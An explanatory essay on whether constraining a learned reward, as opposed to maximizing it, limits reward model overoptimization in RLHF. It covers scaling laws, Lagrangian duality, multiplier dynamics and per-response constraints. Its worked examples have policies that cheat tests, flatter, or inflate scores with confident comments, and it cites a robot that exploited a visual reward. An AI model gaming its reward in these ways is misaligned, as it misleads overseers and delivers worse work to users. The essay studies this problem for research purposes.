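# Does using a learned reward as a constraint rather than an objective limit overoptimization?

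## What does it mean to use a learned reward as an objective, a penalty or a constraint?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number (the reward), and the training algorithm changes the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The system's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose actions. For example, a driving program's policy maps sensor readings to steering and braking, and a language model's policy maps a prompt and the text so far to a probability for every possible next fragment of text.

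Some rewards are easy to write down, such as whether a program passes its tests. But nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a considerate lane change, so developers collect human judgements and fit a model that predicts them. The model's score is a learned reward. It is an imperfect proxy for true quality, which is what people want.

Developers can use a learned reward in training as an objective, a penalty or a constraint. As an objective, it is the quantity that training maximizes. As a penalty, it is one term in a sum with a separate task reward, such as passing tests. As a constraint, it only has to reach a set level while training maximizes the task reward. The choice matters because strong optimization tends to find outputs that the learned reward scores wrongly.

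### From preferences to a score

Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard three-step recipe for language models. First, developers train a model that can follow requests. Second, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the language model based on the scores.

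The preferences usually come as pairs: a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. To turn picks into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives this loss for the standard pipeline.

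The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data don't determine where zero lies or how a score on one prompt compares with a score on another. This hardly matters when the objective is to raise the score, but it matters a good deal when the constraint is that the score must stay above a fixed value such as 2.

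### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when the learned reward keeps rising during training while true quality stalls or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurement of overoptimization, made at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation. Human raters would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers held back a tenth for testing. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest, then optimized a language model against these smaller models while also recording the gold score.

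They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest; no weights change. In reinforcement learning, training updates the language model itself. To put both on one axis the researchers used KL divergence, which measures how far a policy's output distribution has moved from that of the starting policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ].

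It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π₀ would rarely produce. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold score, they found that two simple curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then declines more slowly. The researchers doubt that the second formula holds very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they tested it at n = 60,000.

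Larger reward models had smaller β, so policies could be optimized further against them before overoptimizing. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This result is mildly surprising and rests on only two policy sizes.

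Noise alone would not explain why quality falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the learned reward equals true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, both normally distributed. Then a response that scores two points above average is, on average, one point above average in true quality. The score exaggerates the improvement, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the actual decline to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model learns to reward length, even beyond the point where length helps.

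Optimizing an imperfect score does not always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a score that is too high by the same constant everywhere but still ranks every response correctly. Whether a decline occurs depends on whether the errors are in the responses that optimization favors.

Later work has mostly extended the 2022 result. Rafailov and colleagues found the same hump in methods such as direct preference optimization, which train on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Runs allowed to move far from the starting policy often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000.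 They report that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, further movement brings no more gain and risks overoptimization. More data raises this limit slowly. If data is the bottleneck, doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons takes about a trillion.

Overoptimization still occurs. When Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on a preference reward model alone, its reward score kept rising while its results on outside benchmarks declined. Deployed products show milder forms of the problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an increase in goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's metaphors to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality, which scored outputs with those words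 higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. OpenAI does not explain how it built the signal, so the case is better evidence of how an unnoticed quirk in a reward spreads than of the hump-shaped curve.

### Three formulations in one notation

L(π) is the average learned reward of the outputs of a policy π, and T(π) is their average task reward. Using the learned reward as an objective, a penalty or a constraint gives three optimization problems.

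| Formulation | Training problem | Number chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | maximize L(π) | none |
| Penalty | maximize T(π) + w·L(π) | the weight w |
| Constraint | maximize T(π) subject to L(π) ≥ θ | the threshold θ |

The middle row is a "penalty" because a low learned reward lowers the total. The last row is the standard form of a constrained Markov decision process, a sequential decision problem with one reward to maximize and others that must meet thresholds. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applied this form to reward models for language and is the source of the name "task reward" for the maximized quantity. Algorithms for the constrained problem also commonly use a weighted sum, but during training they raise the weight, called the multiplier, while L(π) is below θ and lower it while L(π) is above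 θ.

Some models score harm instead of merit, and their output is a learned cost. If C(π) is the average cost, the constraint is C(π) ≤ b, and the objective with a penalty is T(π) − w·C(π). These are equivalent to the versions that use a reward, because a cost is a reward with its sign flipped, and a limit of b on the cost is a threshold of −b on the reward.

Suppose a coding assistant has three candidate policies. The task reward is the share of tests passed, and the learned reward predicts how reviewers would rate the code.

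| Policy | T | L | T + 0.15·L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.950 |
| B | 0.70 | 2.0 | 1.000 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.975 |

The objective formulation selects A, which is predicted to please reviewers but fails half its tests. A penalty with w = 0.15 selects B, and so does a constraint with θ = 1.5. If the developers award two points per test instead of one, the penalty formulation switches to C (1.875 against 1.70 for B), because w is fixed and the learned reward now counts half as much relative to the tests. The constraint formulation still selects B.

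L(π) is an average, so a policy can satisfy the average constraint L(π) ≥ 1.5 with a few very bad outputs if enough good ones make up for them. A per-response constraint, which requires every output to reach the threshold, is much stricter.

### The KL term

Developers rarely use the objective formulation bare. The usual training problem for language models is

maximize L(π) − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where β is now a weight that the developer picks, unrelated to the β in the curves above. The extra term exists because the reward model learned from responses close to those of the starting policy, and its scores become less trustworthy further away.

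With a fixed β, this is a penalty on distance. Aouad and colleagues express the same idea as a constraint, maximizing L(π) subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ K. Practical methods often fall between the two. In the training set-up Moskovitz and colleagues describe, the coefficient rises when the KL divergence exceeds a target and falls otherwise, so the apparent penalty acts as a constraint with a multiplier.

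In the exact solution to the penalized problem, each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), up to a normalizing factor. At β = 0.5, one extra point of learned reward makes a response about seven times more likely relative to the others. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A small β therefore preserves very little of the starting policy wherever learned rewards differ widely between responses, whether or not those differences are accurate.

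Unlike a constraint on the learned reward, the KL term restricts the policy itself. Estimating it requires only the two models' probabilities, not human judgements that could be wrong. But it measures how far the policy has moved, not the quality of its outputs. Gao and colleagues found that in their setting the gold score depended only on this distance, whatever the strength of the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. They warned that this result could be sensitive to training settings.

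A small distance from the starting policy also doesn't guarantee a small problem, because, as Wahi points out, an exploit may already lie close to that policy. If a bad habit appears in one response in a thousand, raising its rate to one in ten, with everything else left in proportion, produces a KL divergence of about 0.37 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), which is less than best-of-3 sampling produces.

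### A cap and a floor

Discussions of constrained reward models often merge two questions. One is whether capping the learned reward stops training from raising it past the point where it tracks true quality. The other is whether setting a minimum for the learned reward still protects true quality when training maximizes a different reward that conflicts with it.

Moskovitz and colleagues looked for the value of each reward at which further increases began to lower an independent evaluation score, then trained policies to reach that value without exceeding it. In one variant, training maximizes the rewards subject to upper limits. In another, the rewards must equal their thresholds, and the "task reward" is the negative KL divergence from the starting policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, a 2025 paper that re-implemented the approach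 with a language-model-based reward model, used the same task reward. This objective favors closeness to the starting policy rather than strange outputs, so the policy moves only as far as the threshold requires.

The floor is the constraint formulation in the table above, L(π) ≥ θ. Subject to that constraint, the policy maximizes a task reward that is measured directly, such as the number of tests passed, distance covered or points scored.

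Such rewards are now routine, and Lambert lists reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics and code, as a standard stage of training alongside preference training. But these rewards have gaps too. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a checker that looks only at final answers also rewards lucky guesses and fabricated reasoning.

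Requiring the learned reward to stay above a threshold θ sets no upper limit on it. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the learned reward can then drift past its useful range while training optimizes something else. High task pressure is the larger worry, where task pressure means how strongly training favours the task reward over staying close to the starting policy. When it is high, any output that passes the tests and scores above θ is acceptable, even if that score is wrong.

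We can add a fourth policy, D, to the coding example. It passes 85% of the tests and its code is poor, but confident comments raise its learned reward to 1.6. The constraint formulation with θ = 1.5 selects D over B, and so does the penalty formulation with w = 0.15, which scores D at 1.09 and B at 1.00. A cap on the learned reward would not have helped, because 1.6 is an ordinary score, lower than B's. An experiment can therefore test the floor only if it has a task reward that pushes the policy away from its starting point, a learned reward that must stay above the floor despite that pressure, and a separate measure of true quality to detect policies like D.

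## When do a penalty and a constraint lead to the same policy?

In the coding example, a weight of 0.15 and a threshold of 1.5 both selected policy B at first and then D. Such agreement is common because, under broad conditions, every threshold on the average learned reward has a matching weight. If the training problem also includes a KL term, training with that fixed weight gives exactly the same policy as the constraint. A constraint on the average therefore rarely reaches policies that a penalty cannot. Its main advantage is that developers don't have to know the weight in advance.

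### Constrained Markov decision processes

At each step of a Markov decision process, the system is in a state s, its policy picks an action a, and the system moves to state s′ with fixed probability P(s′|s, a). Each step also earns a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds further rewards that must reach thresholds. The standard reference is Altman's 1999 textbook, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) summarizes its main results.

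With a task reward t(s, a) and a learned reward l(s, a), the problem is to maximize T(π) subject to L(π) ≥ θ, where

T(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ t(s₀, a₀) + γ·t(s₁, a₁) + γ²·t(s₂, a₂) + … ]

and L(π) is the same expression with l in place of t. The factor (1 − γ) turns the discounted total into an average. For a language model answering a single prompt, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and there is only one step.

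Over many steps, T(π) is a complicated function of the policy. The chance of reaching a given state at step three depends on the product of the choices at earlier steps, so doubling one probability doesn't double its effect. The problem becomes simple if we describe a policy by where it spends its time. Its occupancy measure is

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · Pr(sₖ = s, aₖ = a),

the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. These shares add up to 1, and

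T(π) = Σ ν(s, a)·t(s, a) and L(π) = Σ ν(s, a)·l(s, a).

Both are weighted sums, so they are linear in ν. The rule for which values of ν are possible is linear too. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, then for every state

Σₐ ν(s, a) = (1 − γ)·μ(s) + γ · Σ ν(s′, a′)·P(s|s′, a′).

The time spent in a state equals the time from starting there plus the time from arriving there. A CMDP is therefore a linear program, which fast, reliable algorithms can solve. Dividing ν(s, a) by its total over all actions in state s gives the policy.

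Linearity also means that if one policy achieves the pair (L, T) = (0.2, 9) and another achieves (1, 1), each point on the straight line between them is also achievable by some policy. On a graph of T against L, the boundary of what policies can achieve therefore never curves inward.

### The multiplier as an exchange rate

The Lagrangian combines the two rewards using a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

J(π, λ) = T(π) + λ·(L(π) − θ).

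If λ is fixed, the term −λθ is a constant, so maximizing J is the same as training with a penalty of weight w = λ. Let d(λ) be the highest J that any policy achieves at that weight, and let P* be the highest task reward of any policy that meets the constraint. A policy that meets the constraint makes the bracket zero or positive, so its J is at least its T, and therefore d(λ) ≥ P* for every λ. The dual problem is to find the multiplier λ* that minimizes this upper bound. The difference between the lowest bound and P* is the duality gap, and strong duality means the gap is zero.

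*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain et al., 2019) proves that the gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and some policy strictly exceeds the threshold (Slater's condition). The proof works by averaging the occupancy measures of two policies. For example, averaging those of the best policies for thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 gives a policy that meets a threshold of 0.6 and earns the average of their task rewards. The best policy for 0.6 therefore earns at least that much. The same holds for any two thresholds, so the curve of best task reward against threshold is concave. At any point on a concave curve, a straight line can touch it from above, and the slope of that line is −λ*.

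That slope means the multiplier λ* is the exchange rate between the two rewards, so raising the threshold by a small amount δ reduces task reward by about λ*·δ. If the best policy for the task already exceeds the threshold, the constraint does not reduce task reward and λ* is zero.

For example, suppose a language model can respond to a prompt in four ways, two of which are a cheat and flattery. The reward model correctly scores the cheat low but overrates the flattery.

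| Response | Task reward | Learned reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain honest | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Strong honest | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Caught cheat | 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Flattery | 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

If the average learned reward must be at least 0.6, the policy with the highest task reward cheats half the time and flatters half the time. Its average learned reward is exactly 0.6 and its task reward is 5, compared with 4.5 for always giving the strong honest response, but its true quality is only 0.2.

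The matching multiplier is 10. At that weight the cheat scores 9 + 10 × 0.2 = 11 and flattery scores 1 + 10 × 1.0 = 11, while strong honest scores 10.5 and plain honest scores 10. The bound d(10) is 11 − 10 × 0.6 = 5, which equals P*, so the gap is zero. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.61 lowers the best task reward from 5 to 4.9, which matches an exchange rate of 10.

A fixed weight gives the cheat if it is below 10 and flattery if it is above 10. No fixed weight gives strong honest, because that policy lies below the straight line joining the other two on the graph of T against L.

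The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy to within a small error ε, the resulting gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). They tested this on a grid where the short route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge that the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they solved each policy step exactly, and it grew when they made groups of cells share one action rule. They acknowledge that many networks in use are less flexible than the theorem requires, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action.

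The theorem also assumes a single, fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the policy must perform well under a range of transition probabilities and the gap is not zero. The gap returns to zero when the range shrinks to a single value.

### With a KL term, each weight has one best policy

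When the gap is zero, the two problems have the same optimal value, but penalty training may still not find the constrained policy. At a weight of exactly 10, always cheating, always flattering and every mix of the two score the same on the penalized objective, but only the even mix solves the constrained problem.

A KL term breaks the ties. If training maximizes T(π) − β·KL(π‖π₀) + λ·(L(π) − θ), the best policy for each λ follows the exponential formula given earlier, with the combined reward in place of the learned reward:

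π_λ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp[ (t(x, y) + λ·l(x, y)) / β ] / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is exactly one such policy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show that strong duality also holds here. With a single constraint, λ* is unique as long as some policy exceeds the threshold and the learned reward differs between responses to the same prompt. Training once with λ* as a fixed weight then solves the constrained problem.

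In the four-response example, suppose the starting policy gives each response a quarter of the time and β = 1. The matching weight for a threshold of 0.6 is then about 9.78. With either this weight or the constraint, the policy gives the cheat 37% of the time, flattery 31%, strong honest 20% and plain honest 12%. Its true quality is about 0.35. The improvement over 0.2 comes from the KL term, which keeps some probability on the honest responses.

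If the right weight gives the same policy, a constraint matters only when developers don't know that weight or when it changes. Both problems get worse under high task pressure. Huang and colleagues' formulas imply that the average learned reward responds to a small change in λ at a rate equal to the variance of the learned reward across responses, divided by β. A small β therefore makes the outcome very sensitive to the weight:

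| Weight | Share of cheats at β = 1 | Share of cheats at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 41% | 98% |
| 10.5 | 27% | 2% |

At β = 1, a weight that is off by 5% gives a somewhat different policy. At β = 0.1, the same error determines whether the model almost always cheats or almost always flatters. The right weight also changes if developers rescale the task reward, switch to a new set of prompts or adjust β. Unlike a fixed weight, a multiplier that is updated throughout training can adjust to these changes, but only until training ends.

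Huang and colleagues use the formula for π_λ to find λ* before training. They sample responses from the starting policy, score them, and minimize

d(λ) = β · average over x of ln( average over y of exp[ (t + λ·(l − θ)) / β ] ).

With one constraint, finding the weight is easy because it means searching over a single number and d is convex. One illustration used 128 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. This shortcut can miss rare responses. A response with a probability of one in a thousand is absent from 88% of samples of 128. If that response is a cheat with a very high task reward, training may later make it common, and the estimated weight will be too low.

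### Where the equivalence fails

Without a KL term, the ties can be a serious problem. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that solving a CMDP only requires finding λ* and maximizing the combined reward. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a CMDP may have only randomized ones. A training algorithm that uses the correct λ* can therefore return a deterministic policy that violates the constraint or earns less task reward than the constraint allows.

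Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right. On the right, the system stays put and earns 1 on both the main reward and the constrained reward, which must average at least 0. On the left, staying earns 0 on both, while moving right earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained reward. Suppose only the first step counts and the system starts on the left 80% of the time. The best policy that meets the constraint stays on the left with probability 0.75 and earns 0.4 on the main reward, twice as much as the best deterministic policy that meets it. If the system starts on the left only 60% of the time, the best probability of staying falls to one third. The multiplier λ* is 1 in both cases. At that weight, every probability of staying gives the same penalized reward, so λ* alone doesn't determine which probability is best.

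In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe a patrol robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. Every pair of fixed weights either makes the robot split its time wrongly among the regions or leaves all policies tied. They also prove that the policies that solve the constrained problem are always among the best policies at λ*, and that if only one policy is best at λ*, it is the solution.

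A different failure occurs when the system cannot mix. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025; since revised) gives an example with one variable. The problem is to minimize cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) ≤ ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. Since cos(x) falls as x rises, the solution is the largest x allowed, x = arcsin(ε). The penalized version minimizes cos(x) + c·sin(x), which is concave on the interval, so its lowest point is always at one end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, which violates the constraint. If c is above 1, it is at x = 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes cos(x) as large as possible. At c = 1 the two ends are tied. No value of c gives arcsin(ε), not even the correct Lagrange multiplier, ε/√(1 − ε²).

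This doesn't contradict the zero-gap theorem, because the theorem allows randomization. With ε = 0.5, the lowest cosine that a single value of x can achieve is 0.87. Choosing each end of the interval half the time also gives an average sine of 0.5, but it lowers the average cosine to 0.5. Mixing the two ends in different proportions replaces the curved trade-off with a straight line. The cos/sin problem is therefore a good model for constraints on one fixed object, such as a limit on the size of a network. It is a weaker argument about constraints on a language model's average behavior, because language models sample their responses and can randomize freely.

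### The cost of finding the weight

Ramirez and colleagues' other argument applies even when a good penalty weight exists. A weight specifies a trade-off, so developers have to train a model to find out what result it gives. Ramirez and colleagues demonstrate this with a small digit classifier that should keep at most half of its connections active. A bisection search over weights from 0.001 to 1 took seven complete training runs to get within a percentage point of 50%. Earlier work had solved the same problem with a constraint in a single run. All seven networks had a training accuracy of at least 99.96%, so in this case the wrong weights wasted time but hardly affected accuracy.

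In another test, they trained a linear classifier on 400 points and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as penalty weights and as step sizes for updating a multiplier. No penalty weight hit the 70% target. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next value, 2.15, overshot to 75% and cut accuracy to 74%. The multiplier method hit the target at 15 of the 20 step sizes, with 84% accuracy. One of its five failures was at a step size of zero, where the multiplier is never updated.

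The comparison somewhat favors constraints. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the penalty weights tested, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer search might have found a penalty that works. But the result supports their practical point that many step sizes work, while the range of penalty weights that work may be narrow. The penalty weight determines which problem training solves, whereas the step size affects how well training solves it. Updating the multiplier added only about 2% to 5% to run time.

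They still accept penalties for soft preferences, regularizers (terms that discourage extreme solutions) and proxies with no clear threshold. Their criticism also doesn't apply to classical penalty methods, which penalize only violations. They warn that a model can meet a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data, although penalties have the same problem.

The exception for proxies complicates the case for constraining a learned reward. The zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary, so a threshold of 0.6 may mean little by itself. Huang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by requiring a margin over the starting policy's average score, which cancels any constant that the reward model adds to the scores of all responses to a prompt. Developers still have to decide how large the margin should be.

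### Updating the multiplier

Most constrained training looks for λ* during the run. One round has three steps:

1. Sample outputs from the current policy πₖ and average their learned rewards to estimate L(πₖ).
2. Update the multiplier: λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ − η·(L(πₖ) − θ)), where η is the step size.
3. Train the policy for a while on the combined reward t + λₖ₊₁·l.

The maximum in step 2 keeps λ from falling below zero. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the system cannot meet the constraint. As the multiplier grows, the learned reward comes to dominate the sum, and training approaches using that reward as the objective.

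The updates don't always converge. With the same four responses, no KL term, a threshold of 0.6 and η = 2, they cycle if each round trains the policy to its optimum. Starting from λ = 0, the model always cheats and scores 0.2, so λ rises by 0.8 per round. After 13 rounds λ reaches 10.4 and the model switches to flattery. Flattery scores 1.0, so λ drops to 9.6 and the model switches back to cheating, and it keeps alternating forever. Averaged over rounds, the learned reward meets the threshold, but every saved copy of the model either always cheats or always flatters.

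Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this is how the method works in general: the sequence of actions meets the constraint in the long run and earns close to the best possible task reward, but no single policy in the sequence has to do either. To fix this, they give the policy the multiplier as an extra input and keep updating the multiplier during use. This suits a robot on patrol but would be odd for a chatbot, because its answer to one user would then depend on how its answers to earlier users had scored.

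Even when one policy is best, the multiplier λ can overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain this using control theory in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The standard update adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control. λ keeps rising while the policy violates the constraint, so it peaks just as the policy starts to comply. The high λ then pushes the policy well past the threshold. λ falls for as long as there is a surplus, until the next violation begins, so λ and the violation oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart.

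Their remedy, known as PID control, sets the multiplier using three terms. The integral term is the sum of past violations, as before. The proportional term responds to the current violation, so its contribution falls as soon as the violation shrinks. The derivative term responds to how fast the violation is changing and can act before the policy crosses the limit. Stooke and colleagues show mathematically that the proportional term adds damping. In a simulated robot task with a cost limit of 200, the standard method kept oscillating across the limit, while PID control damped the swings and greatly reduced violations. Ramirez and colleagues needed the same kind of damping for the cos/sin problem. Their updates oscillated or got stuck at one end of the interval until they added enough damping, after which they reached arcsin(ε) at every threshold tested.

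Researchers disagree about whether the multiplier should change faster or slower than the policy. Paternain and colleagues, like most work on the subject, have the policy adapt quickly and the multiplier slowly. Szepesvári argues that this "just cannot work" if the goal is a single final policy, and shows a two-action simulation in which the policy swings between extremes until the multiplier is made the faster of the two. Much of the disagreement comes from different goals. Paternain and colleagues prove that the optimal value converges, which can happen while the policy keeps switching. With a KL term, each λ has only one best policy, so a slow multiplier can work because the policy settles once λ does.

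The newest remedy is the optimistic update. In the simplest two-sided problems, plain simultaneous updates spiral outward from the solution. To address this, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, predict the next step of both the policy and the multiplier, then use those predictions to correct the actual step. In their language-model version, the multiplier follows 2gₖ − gₖ₋₁ instead of the current gradient gₖ, which extends the latest trend by one step. They prove that the final policy, not just the average over training, approaches the solution at a geometric rate. For neural networks, they prove only that it gets close, with a remaining error that depends on how accurate each policy update is.

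In a two-action test with β = 0.05, plain updates kept oscillating while the optimistic ones converged. Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model for helpfulness with a safety constraint, using step sizes deliberately large enough to destabilize the plain method. The optimistic version met the constraint and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. But they evaluated the result with the same kind of reward and safety models they had used in training, so the test shows better optimization of the learned rewards but doesn't show whether true quality improved.

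### Average and per-response constraints

If the constraint is on the average, the policy that cheats half the time and flatters the other half is the correct solution, so even a perfectly stable algorithm would find it. Forbidding randomization wouldn't help much, because a model that answers many prompts can cheat on half of them and flatter on the rest. A limit on average harm has the same loophole.

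A per-response constraint with a threshold of 0.6 rules out the cheat, however well the other responses score. Of the remaining three, the strong honest response has the highest task reward, and its true quality is 0.6. With the KL term from before (β = 1 and equal starting probabilities), the model gives the strong honest response 90% of the time, and average true quality is 0.61, compared with 0.35 under the average constraint.

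No fixed weight on the learned reward has this effect, because a weight rewards flattery for scoring above 0.6. But a penalty that applies only to shortfalls does. Suppose the objective for each response is t − c·max(0, 0.6 − l). Flattery gets no credit for its extra 0.4, and the cheat loses 0.4c. For any c above 11.25, strong honest wins. In this example, the choice between a penalty and a constraint matters less than whether a high score on one response can offset a low score on another.

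*Saute RL* (2022) compares the two kinds of constraint on a simulated car that drives to goals while avoiding hazards. Its method is designed to keep every episode within the safety limit, not just the average across episodes. The table shows the safety cost during training, where lower is better.

| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
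| Average constraint, standard multiplier | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| Average constraint, PID multiplier | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Constraint on every episode | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Task performance differed by less than one standard deviation between these methods. The PID multiplier had a lower mean than the standard one but a worse 99th percentile, so lowering the mean didn't remove the worst episodes. The comparison is confounded because the per-episode method also had a far lower mean. Part of its advantage may come from enforcing limits of any kind more effectively.

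The car's safety cost came from the simulator, so a low cost meant few hazards. A reward model can be wrong, as it was about policy D in the coding example. If the reward model gave the cheat 0.6 instead of 0.2, the per-response constraint would allow the cheat, and the model being trained would cheat every time because cheating earns a task reward of 9.

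## What does each formulation do with the reward model's errors?

When measured on the same scale, a reward model's score for a response equals the response's true quality plus an error. The same holds for averages over a policy's responses, so average quality is the average score minus the average error. A constraint on the learned reward sets a minimum average score but does not limit the average error, so by itself it does not guarantee any level of average quality.

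The reward model's average error on the trained policy's responses is the error that matters. Developers usually check a reward model on responses from the starting policy, but training changes which responses are common. The three formulations change this distribution in different ways, so different errors affect each one.

### A task reward that opposes quality

A small model allows an exact calculation. It is an original illustration, not a published result, though its parts are standard. Suppose that among the starting policy's responses, Q and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Training maximizes

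β · (average T) − KL, subject to average S = θ.

Here β is the weight on the task reward T, so a larger β means more task pressure. It is the reciprocal of the previous section's β, which was the weight on the KL term. Let T = −Q, so that each point gained in task reward lowers quality by one point. This T represents the part of a real task reward that conflicts with quality, such as tests that a program can pass by hard-coding the answers.

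The solution again multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential, exp(βT + λS), up to a normalizing factor. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) calls this an exponential tilt.

With T = −Q and S = Q + E, the exponent is (λ − β)·Q + λ·E. Tilting a standard normal variable X by exp(aX) moves its mean from 0 to a and leaves its spread unchanged. Average quality is therefore λ − β and average error is λ. These must add up to θ, so 2λ − β = θ, which gives

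- multiplier: λ = (θ + β)/2
- average quality: Q = (θ − β)/2
- average error: E = (θ + β)/2

The table compares the results for θ = 2 with those for a penalty that gives the learned reward a fixed weight of 1. The results match when there is no task pressure.

| β | Constraint: Q | E | S | Fixed weight: Q | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
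| 4 | −1 | 3 | 2 | −3 | 1 | −2 |

Even without task pressure, half of the score is error, because raising S favours errors that inflate the score as much as it favours good responses. At β = 2 the whole score is error, and quality is back at the starting policy's level. At β = 4 quality is one point below that level, while the score is still exactly 2.

This happens because a higher multiplier λ raises the error E as much as it raises the quality Q. When the task reward lowers quality, λ rises until the score is back at 2, but only half of the recovered score comes from quality.

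At β = 4, quality is still higher under the constraint (−1) than under the fixed weight (−3). But the fixed weight's failure is easier to detect, because its score drops from 2 to −2, which any developer watching the training curves would notice. Under the constraint, the score stays flat while the average error triples.

The difference doesn't show up in KL divergence either. In this model, moving the two averages to Q and E produces a KL divergence of (Q² + E²)/2 nats. At β = 4, this is 5 nats for both methods, although their quality differs by two points.

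Exploitation can also go unnoticed in experiments. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot policy trained on a learned visual reward succeeded at its task more often, but it also more often performed the right action on the wrong object, such as opening a different drawer. Training on the simulator's completion signal raised the success rate without increasing these errors. The two usual checks did not reveal the problem, because the reward model separated successes from failures and the success rate improved.

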